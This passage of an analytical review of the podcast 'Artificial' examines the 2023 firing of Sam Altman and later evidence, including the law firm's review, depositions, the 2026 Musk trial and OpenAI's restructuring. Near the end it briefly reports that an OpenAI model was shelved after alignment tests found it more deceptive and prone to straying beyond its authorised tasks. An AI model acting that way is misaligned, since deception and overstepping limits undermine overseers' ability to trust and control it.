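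Toner's "pass" is not evidence for Musk's theory. She was refusing questions on several subjects, and she says she is adding little about the firing because of an ongoing investigation at OpenAI. In December she had told the newspaper that the board acted because of a lack of trust, not because of safety.

Asked to explain the firing, Toner says several outlets had reported "manipulative and power hungry behavior" by Altman, which had caused problems in previous jobs and among OpenAI's managers. This is the harshest criticism of him in the episode, but Toner presents it as a summary of the press and describes nothing she saw herself. The Journal's own reporting relied partly on people familiar with the directors' thinking. If other outlets used similar sources, she was supporting the board's case with reports that repeated it. She was more forthcoming in May 2024, when she accused Altman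 of repeated dishonesty (Fortune, 2024).

During the crisis, an OpenAI lawyer said the directors could breach their fiduciary duties, the legal obligations they owed to the organisation, if the firing caused the company to fall apart. Toner replied that its collapse "would actually be consistent with the mission", which startled some executives in the room. In the December interview, she said she had taken the lawyer's warning as intimidation. Her point was that the nonprofit existed to make AGI benefit humanity, which did not necessarily require OpenAI to survive.

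She had a good case on a literal reading of the nonprofit's purpose, but her answer understandably alarmed people whose jobs and savings depended on the company. Linebaugh leaves out this exchange, though it shows the conflict between the mission and the business better than anything in the episode.

### Fear of AI and the power of money

Khosla gives the case against the board. After talking to Altman, he was convinced within 24 hours that "there was a kooky board that was doing kooky things". This is not a neutral judgement, because he had a large investment to protect and had heard mainly from Altman. His better argument is that even a board struggles to impose its will on a team that stands behind its leader. He doubted that the directors could make the dismissal last unless they had facts he didn't know about, and it did not last.

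Khosla made clearer what he meant by "kooky" in *OpenAI's Board Set Back the Promise of Artificial Intelligence*, where he blamed "misplaced concern about existential risk", the fear that AI could destroy humanity. He also attacked what he called the directors' "religion of 'effective altruism'". Effective altruism is a movement that tries to do as much good as possible, and many of its members work on dangers from AI. Toner had been active in it and had worked for Open Philanthropy, a foundation based on its ideas, though by then she was distancing herself from the movement. Holden Karnofsky, the director who nominated her, had managed her there, and his wife co-founded Anthropic, the company Toner's paper praised.

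None of this proves that Toner was biased, but the episode never mentions effective altruism. The omission spares her a label that her opponents used to dismiss her. It also reduces Khosla's argument to an insult, when he was objecting to beliefs he thought had no place in running a company.

Fear of AI enters the episode mainly as background. Jin says a "paranoia" runs through the whole industry and explains the odd makeup of OpenAI's board. In this telling, fear of AI is why directors with no shares had the power to dismiss a chief executive, and they used it because they distrusted him. The distinction between fear and distrust is useful but too neat, because a board that exists to make sure AI is safe depends on what the chief executive tells it, so dishonesty about anything important is also a safety problem. Toner made much the same argument in December. Sutskever's complaints apparently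 went further, since Slashdot's *Omissions, Deceptions, Lying. The New Yorker Asks* quotes the magazine's 2026 report that his memos accused Altman of deceiving colleagues about safety procedures.

Hagey concludes that once enormous sums are involved, "no governance structure or highfalutin principles in the world" will stop people with lots of money from getting what they want. The episode has some good evidence for this. The firing threatened a share sale worth a fortune to employees, investors campaigned for Altman, and Microsoft could afford to offer the entire staff new jobs.

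But one company's crisis cannot support a claim about every governance structure, and parts of the episode suggest a narrower explanation. The structure did let four people remove Altman against the investors' wishes, as Hoffman had once promised the staff the board would do if necessary. They failed to keep him out, and Hagey attributes much of that failure to their silence, which left room for "the very loud voices of a bunch of billionaires". A board that had published its evidence might have kept more of the staff, or at least Sutskever. Altman's backers did not win everything either, since Microsoft received no vote and Altman lost his seat on the board. The evidence does support the more limited conclusion that a legal right to fire someone does little good when nearly all the employees are ready to follow him and a rich partner is ready to hire them.

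Linebaugh closes by saying that OpenAI now sells products, has opened an app store and hopes for billions of dollars in revenue. She calls it "the big tech of AI", close to the kind of company its founders had tried not to create. This is a fair description of OpenAI's commercial ambitions, but it fits the company's legal position less well, because the nonprofit board could still dismiss Altman when the episode came out.

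## After the series: later evidence and reception

When the final episode came out in January 2024, a law firm was still investigating the firing, which was Toner's reason for saying so little. The investigation ended within two months. Several of the people involved have since described what happened, some under oath. Their accounts largely confirm what the reporters said about the board's distrust of Altman, but they also say that Mira Murati, whom the episode never mentions, played a leading part.

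### The law firm's review

OpenAI's new board hired the law firm WilmerHale on 8 December 2023. Gerut (2024), in *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board*, reported the result of its investigation on 8 March 2024, when OpenAI announced that Altman would rejoin the board. WilmerHale had interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents, but OpenAI's published summary is only a few hundred words long.

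The firm found that a "breakdown in trust" between Altman and the old board had led to the firing, rather than concerns about product safety, security, the pace of development or the company's finances. This confirms the explanation in episode four and makes Musk's guess about a dangerous discovery unlikely.

WilmerHale also found that the directors had acted hastily, without giving the main people affected advance notice, making a full inquiry or letting Altman respond. It concluded that they had the right to dismiss him, but that his conduct "did not mandate removal". In the episode, Hagey criticises the board mainly for its silence after the firing. The review suggests that the trouble began earlier, because if the directors had tested their complaints first, they would have had more to say when employees demanded reasons.

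The summary includes no finding on whether Altman had misled anyone. The published findings are consistent with the directors having lost trust in him for good reasons or bad ones. Taylor and Summers, who led the board's committee on the review and endorsed Altman's return, had joined the board as part of the settlement that brought him back. Sutskever later testified that he knew of no reason to doubt their independence, but that he had been too far removed from the investigation to judge it.

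### Toner's examples and the new directors' reply

After the investigation ended, Toner gave some of the examples she had withheld in January. In a May 2024 interview with *The TED AI Show*, she accused Altman of withholding information, misrepresenting events at the company and "in some cases outright lying to the board" (Hetzner, 2024, *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*).

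Toner said the board had learned about ChatGPT on Twitter. She said Altman had not told the directors that he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, although he presented himself as a director with no financial interest in the company. He had also given them inaccurate information several times about OpenAI's few formal safety processes, so they couldn't tell how well those processes worked. Toner denied that a technical advance had frightened the board, which more or less answers the question about AGI that she had declined in January.

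Toner also said that when Altman tried to push her out over her academic paper, the directors were "already talking pretty seriously about whether we needed to fire him", and that his attempt strengthened their existing case. A listener to the series could easily take the episode for the start of the trouble, because Linebaugh tells it before any of the other complaints.

Taylor and Summers replied in *The Economist*, where Toner and McCauley had published an article about OpenAI. They said WilmerHale had carefully considered what both women told it, and that they had found Altman "highly forthcoming" in six months of almost daily contact. They added that ChatGPT was a research project built on a model that had been available for more than eight months.

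Hardly anyone at OpenAI expected ChatGPT to matter much, so Altman may not have thought its release worth a message to the board. OpenAI said it put its startup fund in Altman's name because that was the quickest way to set it up, that the arrangement was temporary, and that he had no personal financial interest in it. He gave up ownership in 2024.

Taylor and Summers's reply is weaker on safety. They quoted WilmerHale's finding that safety concerns had not caused the firing, but Toner's complaint was that Altman had given the board wrong information about safety checks. His openness with new directors in 2024 is also weak evidence of how he treated the old ones.

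### Murati and the 52-page memo

Hagey kept reporting the story and published a book about Altman, *The Optimist*, in 2025. The education site DeepLearning.AI summarized an extract in *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which includes details that make Toner's complaint about safety much easier to assess. In the winter of 2022, Altman told the board that a joint safety committee of OpenAI and Microsoft had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Toner later learned that it had approved only one. Altman also failed to tell the directors that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without the committee's approval. According to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*, the use of GPT-4 in India was one of the red flags that led to Altman's firing.

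These are two of the "paper cuts" that the podcast left vague. They are compatible with WilmerHale's finding, since a director could object to being falsely told that GPT-4 had passed checks without thinking the model was dangerous. But they make it much harder to separate a dispute about trust from a dispute about safety.

The larger addition is Hagey's report that Murati, the chief technology officer, told directors of her doubts about Altman, and that she, Toner and Sutskever began to document his conduct. After the firing, Murati and other executives threatened to quit unless the board explained itself or resigned within 30 minutes. She also signed the letter demanding Altman's return. So at least one senior executive both complained about Altman and helped bring him back, which removes much of the apparent conflict between the executives' complaints in the podcast and OpenAI's claim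 of unanimous support for him.

Sutskever described her role in more detail on 1 October 2025, when lawyers in Musk's case against OpenAI questioned him under oath. In the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, the podcast's "list" of about 20 incidents appears as a 52-page memo. Its first page accuses Altman of repeatedly lying, undermining his executives and setting them against each other. Sutskever wrote it because the independent directors, most likely D'Angelo, had asked him for supporting screenshots. He sent it to them as a disappearing email and kept it from Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions with the board "disappear". He also wrote a memo criticising Brockman.

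Most or all of the screenshots came from Murati, as did several of the accusations, which Sutskever had not checked. The memo says, for example, that Y Combinator pushed Altman out for "similar behaviors", including pitting people against each other. Sutskever heard this from Murati, who was relaying a conversation with Brad Lightcap, and he never asked Lightcap about it. When OpenAI's lawyer asked why he had not spoken to other people named in the memo, Sutskever said it hadn't occurred to him. He said he had "fully believed" Murati, but had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge for matters like this".

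This weakens the case as the podcast presents it. Seetharaman describes Sutskever's list and senior executives' complaints as separate, so they sound like two independent warnings. If Murati was one of those executives, as seems likely from Hagey's account, both warnings came partly from her. They could still be true, but the directors had less independent confirmation than a listener would think.

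The deposition also corrects the podcast's account of Sutskever's motives. In the episode, he seems to conclude that Altman must go only after the executives complain. He testified that he had considered removing Altman for at least a year and had been waiting until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam", which happened when several directors left in quick succession. He thought Toner's paper was "not far from obviously inappropriate" and at one point supported removing her from the board. Altman was therefore not alone in objecting to the paper, but the podcast accuses him of lying about what an independent director had said, and Sutskever's testimony does not address that.

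Sutskever also agreed with WilmerHale that the process had been rushed, which he blamed on the board's inexperience. He had not expected OpenAI's employees to "feel strongly either way" about the firing, which helps explain why the directors had prepared so little to tell them.

The episode doesn't mention a merger that, according to Sutskever, the board discussed that weekend, in which Anthropic would have taken over the leadership of OpenAI. He didn't know which side had approached the other first. He was very unhappy about the idea and remembered Toner as its strongest supporter. The talks ended quickly because Anthropic raised practical obstacles. They took place after the firing, so they are poor evidence of why the board acted, though anyone who already thought Toner favoured Anthropic will find them suspicious.

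### Testimony at the trial

Musk's case came to trial in Oakland in the spring of 2026. Ortutay and O'Brien (2026), in *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*, report that Toner, in recorded testimony, described a "pattern of behavior" with "no one single cause" that involved Altman's honesty and his resistance to the board's oversight. Her testimony closely matches the podcast's account. Altman rejected the other witnesses' descriptions of him as dishonest.

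Murati's testimony supplied information missing from the memo. In a recording played in court, she described Altman "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*. *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words* (Peters, 2026) reports her saying that Altman had falsely told her OpenAI's lawyers saw no need for a new model to go through the company's deployment safety board, which reviews models before release.

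Sutskever's memo has a section on what seems to be the same incident, but he knew about it only through Murati. Now Murati, to whom Altman had allegedly lied, was saying so herself under oath. Her testimony also fits Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz's 2026 report in *The New Yorker* that the memos accused Altman of deceiving colleagues about safety procedures. All these accounts may still depend on Murati, so they shouldn't count as three separate confirmations.

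Sutskever confirmed in court that he had written of a "consistent pattern of lying". He and Murati had discussed removing Altman "for a long time", according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). He said he had signed the letter for Altman's return to try to save the company from destruction. That undercuts Hagey's account in the podcast of why he changed sides, because worrying about the consequences of the firing is different from deciding that Altman had been honest. In his deposition he said he still had a financial interest in OpenAI and that the company was probably paying his legal fees, so he had little to gain by damaging its chief executive.

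The trial did not settle whether Altman was honest, or the larger question of whether OpenAI had betrayed its founding purpose. On 18 May 2026, after two hours of deliberation, the jury found that Musk had sued too late. Goldman (2026) explains in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* that the jury did not rule on the merits. The judge dismissed the case and Musk promised to appeal, according to PBS's *Jury throws out Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*. Six months later, *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) still described what had happened in the boardroom as contested.

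### Did money win?

Hagey's conclusion at the end of the series, that no principles or governance structure can withstand enormous sums of money, found some support within months. In May 2024 Jan Leike resigned as joint head of the team studying how to control AI systems much more capable than people. He wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and OpenAI disbanded the team. Hetzner reports that departing employees had also been signing agreements under which they could lose their shares if they criticised the company. Altman said that OpenAI had never taken anyone's shares back and that the clause embarrassed him. The clause may be one reason so few former employees speak on the recording.

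Toner and McCauley came to almost the same conclusion as Hagey, writing in *The Economist* that self-governance "cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives". They had just lost a fight with Altman, but they were also among the few people who had tried to make the structure work.

In October 2025, OpenAI changed that structure by turning its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, which has a stated public purpose as well as a duty to its shareholders. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, controls the corporation and owns about 26% of it. Microsoft owns about 27%, and other investors and employees own the rest, according to the Japanese site 誰が何をしたか覚えていよう, which cites TechCrunch. Bracy (2026), a critic of the change, points in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* to a special "Class N" share that lets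 the foundation control the company's board even if it sells its whole stake.

The nonprofit still formally has the final say, so the trailer's claim about OpenAI's founding ideals is too sweeping if it means that nothing of the original design survives. But the directors also formally had the final say in 2023, and they lost because employees, investors and Microsoft refused to accept their decision. A special class of share doesn't prevent another such refusal. The financial stakes have also grown about tenfold. The employees' share sale in 2023 would have valued OpenAI at almost $90 billion, and by May 2026 Ortutay and O'Brien put its value at $852 billion.

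The promise to work for everyone rather than shareholders is harder to judge. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) quotes a New York Times report that describes the foundation as the country's largest charity. Nearly all of its wealth is tied to OpenAI, with $140.2 billion in shares and $26.8 billion in rights to more, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). The foundation made about $41 million in grants in 2025, or roughly $1 for every $4,000 it held at the end of the year. It's early to draw conclusions from one year's grants, particularly as the restructuring came in late October. But because the foundation's wealth depends on OpenAI's share price, it also has a reason to want the company to make money.

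Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026) that OpenAI had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorised to do. Holding back a finished product costs money, so the decision was the kind of costly signal that Toner's paper had recommended. It also counts against the strongest form of Hagey's claim, though OpenAI had a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, on sale by November.

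Less than two weeks after that report, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to the Associated Press article *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (October 2026), OpenAI accused them of a "breach of trust" over sensitive information and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers accused the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models, and that talking to METR was his job. An outsider can't tell who is right without seeing the messages in question.

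A company can delay an unsafe model and still punish employees who raise inconvenient safety concerns, so neither event cancels out the other. Together they support a weaker version of the podcast's thesis, that commercial pressure has changed OpenAI a great deal but the company still sometimes makes sacrifices for safety. Other companies are also still trying to make governance work. Stokel-Walker explains that when Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, its founders kept 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, and an independent trust had the power to appoint most of its directors. The trust has not yet been tested in a crisis like OpenAI's.

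### Reception and rival podcasts

*Artificial* seems to have had no full review from a professional critic. Nyemissioner, the Swedish investing site that made the playlist, recommended it, but its short write-up mostly repeats the newspaper's description and doesn't assess the reporting. Hagey's later newspaper article on the firing, from March 2025, had a clearer impact, as lawyers for both Musk and OpenAI questioned Sutskever about it at his deposition.

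The series doesn't appear among the audio honours of SABEW, an American association of business journalists, for either year in which episodes came out. SABEW's *2023 Best in Business Awards* lists *Hot Money: The New Narcos* as the audio winner for large newsrooms, and The Information as the winner of a breaking-news award for its coverage of Altman's firing. The audio prize in SABEW's *2024 Best in Business Awards* (2025) went to a Washington Post story about a scam. The Gerald Loeb Awards, another set of American prizes for business journalism, honoured *Spellcaster* for audio in 2024 (UCLA Anderson, 2024) and an MSNBC series the next year (Roush, 2025, *Bloomberg, WSJ, NY Times among Loeb winners*). The newspaper may never have entered *Artificial* for any of these awards, so its absence is little evidence of what the judges would have thought of it.

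Some of the people who made the series have been recognised for other work. The Webby Awards' *The Journal* (2024) names the daily podcast as an honoree, but the honour is for the programme as a whole. The Overseas Press Club of America's *The Lowell Thomas Award 2024* cites Linebaugh, Maria Byrne and Annie Minoff together for another series, "The Missing Minister". Nathan Singhapok, who mixed the sound for the final episode, was on the team behind "Camp Swamp Road", listed as a finalist in The Pulitzer Prizes' *Staff of Pablo Torre Finds Out* (2026).

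Two other podcasts received more recognition for their coverage of OpenAI. Bloomberg's *Foundering: The OpenAI Story*, hosted by Ellen Huet, came out in June 2024, after WilmerHale had finished and Toner had spoken. It received an honourable mention from SABEW and a Silver Tower, a second-level prize, from the New York Festivals. Kevin Roose and Casey Newton, who host the New York Times technology podcast *Hard Fork*, interviewed Altman two days before the board fired him and released three episodes in five days during the crisis. Those episodes were a finalist for an audio award, according to the Online News Association's *Mayhem at OpenAI*. *Artificial* could not match that speed, and it came out before most of the evidence now available. *The Last Invention* (2025) is a less direct rival because it deals with the wider argument about AI.

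In May 2024, four months after the last episode, OpenAI agreed to pay News Corp, which owns The Wall Street Journal, for the use of its journalism. *The Journal* disclosed the deal in a follow-up on OpenAI that October. The agreement gives listeners a reason to watch for bias in the newspaper's later coverage, but there is no sign that it softened the series, which ends by comparing OpenAI to the big technology companies its founders had distrusted.
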